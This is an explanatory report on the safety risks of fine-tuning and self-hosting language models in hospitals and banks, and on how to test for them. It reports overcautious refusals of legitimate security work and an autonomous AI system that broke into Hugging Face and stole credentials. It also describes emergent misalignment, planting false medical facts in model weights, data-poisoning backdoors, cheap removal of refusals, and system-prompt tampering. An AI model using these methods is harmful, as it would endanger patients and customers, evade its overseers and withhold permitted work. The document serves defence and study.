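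In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 3 billion weights on healthcare, legal and financial data. Gemma-2 2B was affected most. The share of 200 harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5 percent to 11.8 percent after healthcare training, 4.3 percent after finance and 2.2 percent after law. Llama 3.2 1B's failure rate rose from 8.5 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning. Gemma's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 53 to 46 percent after healthcare training, and a hospital may care more about that drop than about the change in refusals.

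These figures come from a corrected version dated September 2026. The first version reported that Llama's refusals had collapsed after legal training, with a failure rate of 70 percent, but the correct rate was 10.2 percent. The scoring program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. Llama used curly apostrophes, so the program counted those refusals as compliance.

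### Emergent misalignment

The datasets discussed so far contained mostly good answers. In emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world.

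Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common this is in 12 open-weight models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, so that they could subtract the drift that any fine-tuning might cause. They repeated both runs with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

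Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. But all 12 became misaligned when the researchers trained them on reckless medical advice. This is partly unsurprising, because the test includes questions about safety and harm, and the training directly teaches models bad answers to those. Seven of the 12 also got worse on a separate test of truthfulness, which overlaps less with medical advice. Both experiments affected larger models more. Bonn's pilot model is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, though Schreiber and Goldstein did not test it.

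Fine-tuning on a hospital's routine letters is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that researchers have reported to cause it, several of them containing clinical, legal or financial advice. But those datasets are meant to teach bad behaviour, whereas a hospital archive contains scattered mistakes among mostly sound work. The risk is more plausible when much of the data shares the same fault. A bank might train on sales calls from a period when its staff routinely misled customers about fees, or on old code full of security holes. A medical school might deliberately train a model to give wrong advice so that students can practise correcting it. Someone could also poison the data by planting bad examples.

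It is unclear how bad the data has to be to cause emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in about 5 percent of coherent replies after training on unusual but harmless preferences, such as odd aesthetic tastes. That is similar to some rates that other researchers found with deliberately bad code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on minor features of the data, such as answer length, and may partly be a product of how researchers build their datasets. To screen data before training, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to predict whether a dataset will cause emergent misalignment and to flag the rows that would contribute to it.

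### What to measure before and after fine-tuning

An organization should run the same tests on the original model and the fine-tuned one, with the system prompt and settings its staff will use. If it tests only the fine-tuned model and finds that the model complies with 8 percent of harmful requests, it can't tell whether fine-tuning raised or lowered that rate.

The hospital also has to test every version it intends to deploy. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, one small Llama model scored from 73 to 82 percent on harmfulness after the same training on the same data, depending on the random seed. A good result in March is therefore weak evidence about the version that the hospital retrains in June. Small test sets add noise. If a model's true failure rate on harmful requests is 10 percent, a test with 200 such requests will usually show a rate between 6 and 14 percent.

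Automated judges can handle the volume, but people should read a sample of the replies. Reading a few dozen would probably have revealed both the single-letter answers and the curly apostrophes. The sample should include replies to legitimate requests, because a model can look safe by refusing everything. When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly to the smaller MedGemma's instructions, the model's refusal rate for harmless commands rose from 7 percent to 96 percent. A hospital could include a pharmacist's question about toxic doses, and a bank could include a fraud investigator's question about how a scam works.

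Refusal tests alone can miss other damage. Schreiber and Goldstein found both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness in only five of the 15 affected runs, so an organization needs to test for each. Models that read scans also need tests with images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a small model on racist comments about photographs of faces. Its misalignment score on unrelated questions was 71 out of 100 with images and 41 with text alone.

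Testing saved versions from the middle of training can show when the damage starts. For models trained on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein could usually find an earlier version that had learned at least 90 percent of the task without measurable misalignment, but they never found one for models trained on reckless medical advice. Other methods prevent or repair drift by changing the training itself.

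An organization that hosts its own model can also read the model's internal signals, which a vendor's customers normally can't. Cao and colleagues apply a probe to these signals just before the model begins its reply. The probe ranks fine-tuned versions of one model fairly well by how much their refusals have weakened, without requiring the model to write any answers. A team that retrains often could use it as a quick alarm, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and its readings can't be compared between different models.

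General safety tests mostly cover crime, hate speech and similar topics, so a hospital also needs a medical test. MedSafetyBench (2024) is a set of harmful medical requests based on the American Medical Association's principles on matters such as patient welfare and confidentiality. Paramkusham notes that publicly available medical models often fell short of its standards. The test covers only text conversations, and a good result would not show that a model answers legitimate clinical questions correctly. A hospital outside the United States would also have to add questions about its own country's laws.

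SORRY-Bench, the set of 440 unsafe requests that Fraser and colleagues used, covers financial crime and unqualified financial advice. A bank could add requests based on its own work, such as asking the model to hide the real reason for a loan refusal or reveal one customer's balance to another. Compliance staff should decide what counts as a safe answer, and the engineers should keep these requests out of the training data, because a model trained on them may pass the test and still fail on similar requests.

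## Deliberate tampering with a model's weights or training data

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning works best when the engineer who trained it wants to find any damage. A malicious insider may want the model to look normal but give wrong answers on one subject. For example, a drug company could bribe a hospital's engineer to make the model favour its product, or an angry employee could want the hospital to fail. An insider can change the weights directly or plant bad examples in the data colleagues will use for fine-tuning. Researchers have done both in experiments with medical questions, and the altered models kept most of their general ability.

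### False facts planted in the weights

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues gave an early demonstration of such tampering in medicine. They altered four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights each: GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical model built on Llama-2.

Language models seem to store many facts in layers that work somewhat like a lookup table. A word such as "insulin" produces a pattern of internal signals, the key *k*. The layer's matrix *W* turns this key into a value *v*, which represents what the model associates with the word:

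v = Wk

The team altered one such matrix, which held about 1.1 percent of a model's weights, so that it returned a false value for the chosen key and nearly the same values as before for other keys. In the LoRA formula from the background section, the correction had a rank of 1, the lowest possible.

The team tested 1,025 false statements, planting one in each attack. One was that insulin treats low blood sugar. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a nurse who followed that advice could kill the patient. On average, the altered models gave the correct ending of a sentence a lower probability than before and the false ending a much higher one, even when the team reworded the sentence. One attack on GPT-J planted the claim that the blood-pressure drug nitroprusside treats high blood sugar, and the model then repeated it confidently in answers to different questions about the drug.

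The effect was less complete on exam questions. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination and planted them in Llama-3. The altered model's answers differed from the original's 36 percent of the time. But an insider might need to change only one answer, and could check that the change worked before deploying the model.

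To see whether the attack damaged the models in general, the team measured perplexity on ordinary text. Here it describes how well the altered model itself predicts the text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each piece of text before seeing it. Perplexity did not change after the attacks, as one would expect from the formula. Suppose a test text has 100,000 pieces and the tampering cuts the probability of only one piece, from 0.5 to 0.001. The average of log *p* falls by about 0.00006, and a perplexity of 10 rises to 10.0006. Nobody would notice the difference, even though the model now gets the altered fact wrong almost every time.

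Han and colleagues found that direct editing was better than fine-tuning on the false statements at planting the intended fact and leaving unrelated answers alone. Editing Llama-3 this way also made attempts to get harmful answers succeed 58 percent of the time, up from 2 percent, so a small edit can remove refusals as well as change facts.

The experiments covered only models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to larger ones. The model in Bonn's pilot was more than 80 times as large as the biggest they tested. GPT-4o wrote the test statements, and a doctor checked only 50 of them and found that 47 matched the intended false fact. These limits don't overturn the main finding, but they make it hard to say how reliably an insider could alter the models that hospitals use now.

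Letting the model look up guidelines would help only partly. Han and colleagues point out that a tampered model could still direct a doctor to the wrong information, and that a doctor short of time may not check the answer against the guideline. In their example, the correct maximum dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) is 4,000 milligrams a day. If a model doubled that figure and the doctor trusted it, the patient could suffer liver damage.

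### Poisoned examples for fine-tuning

More people in a hospital are likely to be able to poison a model than to edit it directly, because poisoning requires only a way to add or change training examples, while direct editing requires permission to overwrite the model's file.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning with 1,200 real discharge notes from the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. For each patient, they had a language model write a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe, and which diagnostic tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding, and ordered scans whether or not the patient needed them.

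Researchers fine-tuned models on the notes of 1,000 patients and tested them on the notes of another 200. The table shows how often Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Original model (%) | After fine-tuning on normal answers (%) | After fine-tuning on poisoned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5 | 100.0 | 12.9 |
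| Dangerous drug combination | 3.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| Ultrasound | 40.0 | 36.3 | 100.0 |
| CT scan | 79.5 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| X-ray | 74.0 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| MRI scan | 36.0 | 46.8 | 98.0 |

Comparison with the model trained on normal answers shows that the poisoned data caused the harmful advice and fine-tuning alone did not. But normal training also moved the X-ray rate by almost 14 points, so a hospital that saw a rise of that size after an update couldn't assume that someone had tampered with the data.

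The poisoned models also gave reasons for their advice. They might say that a patient's condition made side effects from the vaccine more likely. A plausible reason makes a bad recommendation harder to reject, especially for someone outside the specialty. But Yang and colleagues also found more obvious errors, such as recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

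Adding harmful instructions to the prompt had similar effects without any training. With Llama-3.3 70B, vaccine recommendations fell to 2.5 percent and the dangerous combination rose to 86 percent. Such instructions are easier to spot by inspection than false recommendations trained into the weights, which people can't read the way they can read a system prompt.

### Rare triggers and smaller amounts of poison

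The models in Yang and colleagues' main test gave harmful advice to most patients. A hospital pharmacist would soon notice a model that kept prescribing ibuprofen with warfarin. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would more likely plant a backdoor with a rare trigger. At a bank, the trigger might be the name of one mortgage broker, and the model would write favourable credit summaries for that broker's clients.

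It is unclear how much poisoned data this would take. Yang and colleagues found that harmful behaviour increased with the share of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off when about three quarters of the examples were poisoned. An insider would struggle to hide that much poisoned data. However, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred examples would be a tenth of Yang and colleagues' training set and a much smaller share of a large hospital archive. The difference is plausible because a model has less to learn to react to one phrase than to give a new recommendation, with reasons, for all kinds of patients.

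An attacker can also poison a model's training data before an organization downloads the model. Researchers at NYU Langone Health studied attacks in which someone places false medical claims online for developers to collect as training data. Goh and colleagues report that misinformation in only 0.001 percent of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical advice. Hospital staff can't inspect a developer's whole training set, but an outsider using this attack has little control over which hospital receives the model or what it does there, while an insider can target one department.

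Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the main methods of safety training. An organization that suspects tampering should therefore return to a trusted copy of the original weights. If the backdoor came from poisoned data, the organization also has to find and remove the poisoned examples before fine-tuning again, or it may reintroduce the backdoor.

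### Larger weight changes as a warning sign

Yang and colleagues looked for traces of poisoning in the LoRA adapters of Llama-3.3 70B. They compared adapters trained on data in which none, half, or all of the examples were poisoned. The largest absolute values in the adapters' matrices *A* and *B* tended to be higher when more of the data was poisoned, and the difference was clearer in *B*.

One possible reason is that the model already tends to give sensible medical advice, so training has to change it more to make that advice harmful. The difference in *B* fits this explanation, because *B* starts at zero and the size of its numbers reflects how far training has moved them.

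A team could use unusually large values as a reason to examine an adapter more closely. These values are poor evidence on their own because no normal size applies to every adapter, and more training, a different rank or an unfamiliar task could also change them. Yang and colleagues note that a model is hard to judge without a clean one for comparison. A hospital could train a second adapter with the same settings on data it trusts. But if it had enough trusted data to do that, it might do better to use the new adapter and discard the suspicious one.

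A more careful attack may not leave this sign. The comparison used adapters with at least half of their training data poisoned, and a small backdoor might leave much less of a trace. An insider who edits the original weights, as Han and colleagues did, leaves no trace in the adapter.

Yang and colleagues then tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking the adapter's weights until their distribution resembled that of a clean adapter. This worked best for X-rays, where the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 72 percent. They suggest this is because X-rays were generally the task most resistant to the attack. Rescaling also can't separate useful learning from harmful learning, because it changes the size of the weights without regard to what they do.

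With the repair's published formula and settings, weights close to zero would shrink by less than 2 percent. Such a small change had a surprisingly large effect on X-rays, so other teams should repeat the experiment before a hospital relies on the repair. Even an attack success rate of 72 percent would be far too high for clinical use.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss tampering

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on normal or poisoned answers, then tested them on three sets of medical exam questions. Across nine comparisons, the poisoned version scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than the clean one. The largest drop was on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research articles, where the model fine-tuned on dangerous drug advice scored 61.2 percent and its clean counterpart scored 67.7. But another clean version scored 61.6 on the same test, so a hospital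 would have little reason to find 61.2 suspicious. They did not publish the same comparison for Llama-3.3, so the evidence on this point is weaker for open-weight models.

A model's exam score is an average over hundreds or thousands of questions. If someone plants one false fact and one question in 1,000 asks about it, the score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Most exams would not ask about it. A backdoor is even harder to detect from exam scores, because the model answers normally unless a question contains the trigger.

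Goh and colleagues recommend tests of clinical reasoning, such as ClinicBench and OpenAI's HealthBench, in addition to exams. They argue that a poisoned model may answer a short question correctly but show faulty logic when it works through a complicated case. Such tests are a reasonable way to find general weaknesses, but no experiment supports the claim that they expose tampering. Yang and colleagues' poisoned models gave convincing explanations, which is evidence against it. A long case also can't reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

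A second language model may not catch the errors either. Han and colleagues mention such checks as a common defence, but when Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish normal answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1 percent. That is so much worse than guessing that the test may have been flawed, but the result still doesn't support relying on a second model.

Rewording the question worked better at first. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased the inputs to their poisoned models, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 43 points for GPT-4o and 17 points for Llama-3.3 70B. An answer that changes after a harmless rewording could therefore be a sign of tampering. But when the poisoned training data also contained paraphrases, rewording the inputs lowered the average success rate by only 10 points for GPT-4o and raised it by about one point for Llama. The false facts that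 Han and colleagues planted also survived rewording.

### What a targeted test needs

A targeted test should start from the wrong answers that would do the most harm or earn someone the most money. In a hospital, these include wrong answers about maximum doses, dangerous drug combinations, thresholds for follow-up scans, and the choice between competing products. A bank could focus on credit recommendations, fraud warnings and advice about its own investments. Goh and colleagues also recommend cases that resemble the department's actual patients, since a general exam may contain few such cases.

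The organization should ask the model about each fact directly, in several wordings, and as part of a realistic case. It can then compare the answers with those of the original model and the last approved version. A doctor or compliance officer should review any differences that matter. The original is a better reference than a different model because even untampered models disagree with each other. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient in Yang and colleagues' test, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8 percent.

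Testers can look for backdoors by changing one detail of the input at a time. A bank could send the model two copies of a loan application that differ only in the broker's name, and a hospital could vary the name of a drug's manufacturer. If the recommendation repeatedly changes with the name, the organization should investigate. This method works best when testers can guess who might benefit from tampering. It is much less useful when the backdoor is triggered by a meaningless phrase that only the attacker knows.

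Random testing is a weak substitute for good guesses about the trigger or the altered fact. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 requests, 1,000 random requests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If an insider changes one of 10,000 important facts, a test of 500 random facts has only a 5 percent chance of including it. Tools that scan models for backdoors may help when guesses fail, and comparing the weights with the approved version can reveal an edit without querying the model.

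The people who train the model should not write this test or see its questions. The questions also need to change between updates, because an insider could learn them from previous reports. In a small hospital with only one machine-learning engineer, a pharmacist and a senior doctor could keep the questions and run the test through the ordinary chat window.

### The limits of screening training data

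Reading a sample of the training data is worthwhile, especially for catching crude poisoning. If 100 of 10,000 letters are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. The reader still has to recognize it, and a letter that recommends the wrong drug for a complicated patient may look like an honest mistake or an unusual clinical decision.

Automated screening can also miss harmful training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean data. Even if each batch passes screening, the combined set may be unsafe, so an organization has to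 test the model trained on the full set.

Knowing where the data came from can narrow the search. Goh and colleagues recommend that when developers train a model on patient records, they document which systems the notes came from and which period they cover. If the hospital also records who added or edited each example, it can check whether suspicious examples share a source. But this works only if the person who prepares the data can't change the record.

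Good records of where training data came from may not help if the false information entered through normal work. The Swedish medical university Karolinska Institutet (2026) published an interview about a hypothetical attack in which a group arranges many apparently genuine medical visits and gives scripted histories. An AI system transcribes these into patients' records, which the hospital later uses as training data. The attackers would not need access to the training system. An employee who writes in patients' records could do something similar with less effort, and every entry would have a legitimate source.

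### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known public accusation that an insider interfered with AI training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. On 19 October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern worked on a team that develops advertising technology. ByteDance also reported the matter to industry associations and the intern's university.

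In November the company sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and asked for a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the doctoral student tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. There appears to be no public report of a ruling, so these remain allegations.

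The extent of the damage is disputed. Posts on Chinese social media described disruption to training on more than 8,000 advanced graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024), a Fortune story, put the figure at $10 million in its headline. ByteDance called such reports exaggerated and said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected. It is suing for much less than those estimates, but a company may seek less than it lost when the defendant is a student.

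Accounts of the target and method also differ. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the lawsuit concerns an attack on infrastructure for training large language models, whereas TechNode describes interference with a research project inside the advertising team. Both could describe the same attack if the team was training its own experimental language model. A recording about the uploading of malicious code also circulated online, but it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports that, on the same day, someone published a claim that it was fake.

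The intern's exact permissions are not public. If the company's account is right, his access as an intern was enough to change code that affected colleagues' training, and the interference continued into a second month. Hospitals often rely on doctoral students and temporary researchers for machine-learning work, so they should check whether such staff can change a shared training project without a colleague's approval.

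The alleged motive, anger about access to computers, was also fairly ordinary. An employer that watches only for bribery or foreign spies could overlook it.

The case is less informative about hidden errors in a finished model. These accounts contain no allegation that the intern made a model give its users wrong answers. Disrupted training can waste money and delay a project, and colleagues have reason to investigate when their experiments fail. If a tampered model kept working but gave a hospital bad advice about one drug, the hospital might not notice any failure to investigate.

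### The lack of known cases at hospitals and banks

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an insider poisoning a hospital's language model. In the Karolinska Institutet interview, the researcher calls the scripted-visits scenario "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident". Goh and colleagues likewise support their warnings about poisoning with experiments. It is unclear whether a bank has had such a case.

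The lack of reports is weak evidence that tampering hasn't happened. Language models make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them, so a doctor who sees a wrong dose will probably assume it is an ordinary error. The Karolinska researcher also warns that detection may be slow, particularly where privacy rules limit access to data. An organization that discovers tampering may also prefer to dismiss the person quietly. ByteDance confirmed its case about two months after the dismissal, when rumours had already spread.

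If ten hospitals had suffered such an attack and each case had a 5 percent chance of becoming public, there would still be a 60 percent chance that none had become public. It could also be that no such attacks have happened, since hospitals have been fine-tuning their own language models for only a few years and an insider who wants money can usually find an easier way to steal it.

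## Staff who remove refusals or rewrite a model's instructions

Making a model stop refusing is much easier than secretly poisoning it, which takes planning. Some staff may remove refusals openly because refusals hold up their work. They can edit the weights, rewrite the system prompt or change the model's internal signals while it runs.

### Refusals removed in under ten minutes

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of its journalists had used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had declined, including one about the dose of ricin that gives a 50 percent chance of death. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety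 group, also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had its refusals removed. It wrote code for stealing credit card details and responded to a question about dispersing chlorine gas in a crowded room.

The ricin answer is good evidence that the refusals were gone but weaker evidence of danger, since toxicology references give similar figures and a poison centre may need them.

The American law firm Akerman (2026) explains in a client alert that safety training tends to confine refusal to a part of the model's processing that such tools can find and suppress. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can refuse fewer harmful requests while still distinguishing them from harmless ones. Akerman also states that the altered model keeps its full capabilities, but the newspaper reported no test of this, so a hospital that found such a model on its servers would have to check the model's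 ordinary medical answers too.

Removing refusals was already cheap before the newer tool came out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists earlier experiments. In one, researchers used a LoRA adapter to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Another team needed only about 100 training examples. These teams knew how to train a model, but the newer tool doesn't require that knowledge.

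The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and one person can account for many downloads. But Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. An insider can therefore download a finished model instead of spending ten minutes altering one. An engineer could also install one by mistake if its name resembles the original's.

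Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the International AI Safety Report that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They add that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do it, and that the main concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But the journalist's test, three months after the report came out in February, is a reason to doubt that lack of skill will stop many people. And an employee who isn't malicious still has an incentive if the model keeps refusing to help with their work.

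Developers can make dangerous uses harder by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues find that it works best when developers filter out whole fields of science or engineering, and that it does not produce lasting refusals. Filtering would do little for a bank worried that its model will help staff mislead borrowers, because a model needs no specialized knowledge to write a misleading letter, only the ability to write clearly.

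### What the employer's systems add

An employee who wants a model without refusals can run one at home, but one advantage of altering the employer's copy is access to more computing power. The server in Bonn can run a far larger model than an ordinary home computer can.

The model's access to internal data matters more. If the application checks permissions itself, an altered model can open only the files that the employee's account can open, but it can work through them much faster than a person. A dishonest loan officer might have it search hundreds of files for elderly customers with savings and draft a persuasive letter to each. The original model might refuse to write the letters. If the altered model can also send messages or edit records, it could carry out the plan. Organizations should therefore limit data access and actions in the surrounding software, because removing the model's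 refusals doesn't affect limits enforced there.

Colleagues also trust the employer's assistant and don't know that someone has altered it, whereas at home only the person who altered the model would see its answers. Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant for a harmless-sounding reason to give a customer whose loan was refused on illegal grounds. The original model might decline and mention the law, but the altered one would supply a reason.

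The employer may also be liable for the harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and the answer will depend on the country and the case. A bank that ran the altered model on its own servers for its own customers would probably struggle to blame the developer. Akerman advises organizations to treat their own governance as the main protection for a model they host, and to ask whether their supplier contracts cover models with refusals removed. This advice is sensible, though the firm has an interest in selling it.

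Akerman also warns that any user with access to the weights and a standard computer can remove the safety training. Most employees, however, have only a chat window. They could alter a public copy at home, but it would not affect their colleagues until someone installed it on the employer's server. Restricting who can install a model or choose which one an application calls is therefore more useful than blocking the tools that alter models.

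### The case for fewer refusals

Security staff have good reason to want a model that refuses less. They may have to examine malicious software to stop an attack, and their questions can look much like an attacker's.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, 34.3 percent of those for malware analysis and 43.8 percent of those for hardening, which means making a system harder to attack. They refused 30.5 percent of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests.

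The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorized or on the defending team, but only 11.6 percent of the rest. Students may have said this more often when asking for something sensitive, which could explain part of the gap. But when the researchers reworded those requests to leave out the claim, refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding a line to the system prompt describing its users as authorized security staff will solve the problem.

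The three models in the study date from 2024, so the exact refusal rates are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the requests, while Llama 3.3, with its safety training intact, refused only 6.6 percent. A security team may therefore be able to get most of the help it needs by choosing another model instead of altering one.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the system broke in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted AI to help it reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading hosted models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.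 The security company PromptArmor quotes Hugging Face as saying that the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the records left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other organizations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers before an incident. It benefits when companies use open-weight models, but it wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face does not mention removing any refusals from GLM-5.2 in its account.

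Vendors now offer vetted security teams more permissive access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme in which approved defenders get fewer refusals for tasks such as malware analysis, while safeguards still block credential theft and malware deployment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access. Anthropic aims to answer an application, or ask for more information, within seven business days, which would be too slow for an organization that applied during an attack. Anthropic also normally requires customers to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

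| Option for a security team | Help with malware analysis | Where the incident data goes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | Safeguards may block it | To the vendor | May fail in the middle of an incident |
| Hosted model with vetted access | Mostly available | To the vendor, which usually retains it | Needs approval in advance; the vendor can withdraw it |
| Unaltered open-weight model in-house | Depends on the model; GLM-5.2 worked for Hugging Face | Stays on the premises | The team has to test and maintain it |
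| In-house model without refusals | Available | Stays on the premises | Will also help anyone else who reaches it |

### An approved model or a ban

A ban on models without refusals is easy to understand, and it makes any such model on the network a clear violation. It suits a small clinic where nobody analyses malware. In a large bank, it could push security staff to run private copies on laptops, where the bank has no logs. Gartner's survey about prohibited AI tools is a reason to take this risk seriously.

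An approved model is probably the better choice for an organization with its own security team, provided the team first tries unaltered models on real requests from past incidents. If those fail, a model without refusals should run as a separate service for named analysts, with no connection to patient records or customer accounts. The approval should have an end date, and somebody outside the team should read the logs. The service must also reject requests from every other application. Otherwise an administrator could connect the general assistant to it, and the whole staff would be using a model without refusals.

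The organization has an advantage over a vendor because it knows who its analysts are. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a user's stated purpose is unreliable because malicious users can hide their intent. It proposes judging the technical content of a request by properties such as how much it would contribute to an attack and how often legitimate users need it. A bank can judge requests this way and also check the person's job. It would still need the logs, because an analyst can be the malicious insider.

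The same approach could work for toxicologists who need frank answers about lethal doses. Their model would need access to medical references but rarely to patients' names.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unauthorized changes to a system prompt in 2025 after its chatbot Grok gave biased political answers. The first incident was in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

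The second began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the altered prompt caused those answers.

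xAI wrote in its 16 May statement that the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems miss. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so the public could comment on every change.

xAI did not disclose who made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that the change was unauthorized, and a company has an obvious reason to blame one employee. But whoever was responsible, a short piece of text was enough to change a public chatbot's answers without any retraining.

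Someone could do the same to a hospital's or bank's assistant, and people would probably take longer to notice. Grok's answers were bizarre, and anyone on X could see them. A bank's administrator could add an instruction to recommend the bank's own funds whenever an adviser asks about retirement savings. The answers would look normal, and each adviser would see only a few of them. Yang and colleagues found that harmful instructions in a prompt could distort medical advice about as much as poisoned training data. They put the instructions in each request, but instructions in a system prompt could probably have a similar effect, since they also reach the model as text.

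xAI's promised controls carry over with some changes. A hospital doesn't have to publish its prompt to the world, but it can show it to the clinicians who use the assistant, and one of them may spot a wrong threshold for a follow-up scan. A bank may have to hide its fraud rules from most staff and show them only to compliance officers. Either way, the displayed prompt has to be the one the application is actually using, since an insider could change the live version and leave the displayed one alone.

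Review works best when the software enforces it, because people can get around a review process, as someone did at xAI. The application should load only prompts that a second person has approved, and the administrator who writes them should not control the approval system. The organization also needs a record of every change, including temporary ones. Hospitals operate overnight, so an alert about a change made at 3 a.m. should reach someone before morning.

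### Steering a model while it runs

Reviewers can read a system prompt, and they can compare a file of weights with the approved copy. Activation steering avoids both checks. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, *h*, to the next. In a simple form of steering, the inference server adds another list, *v*, multiplied by a chosen strength, *c*:

h′ = h + cv

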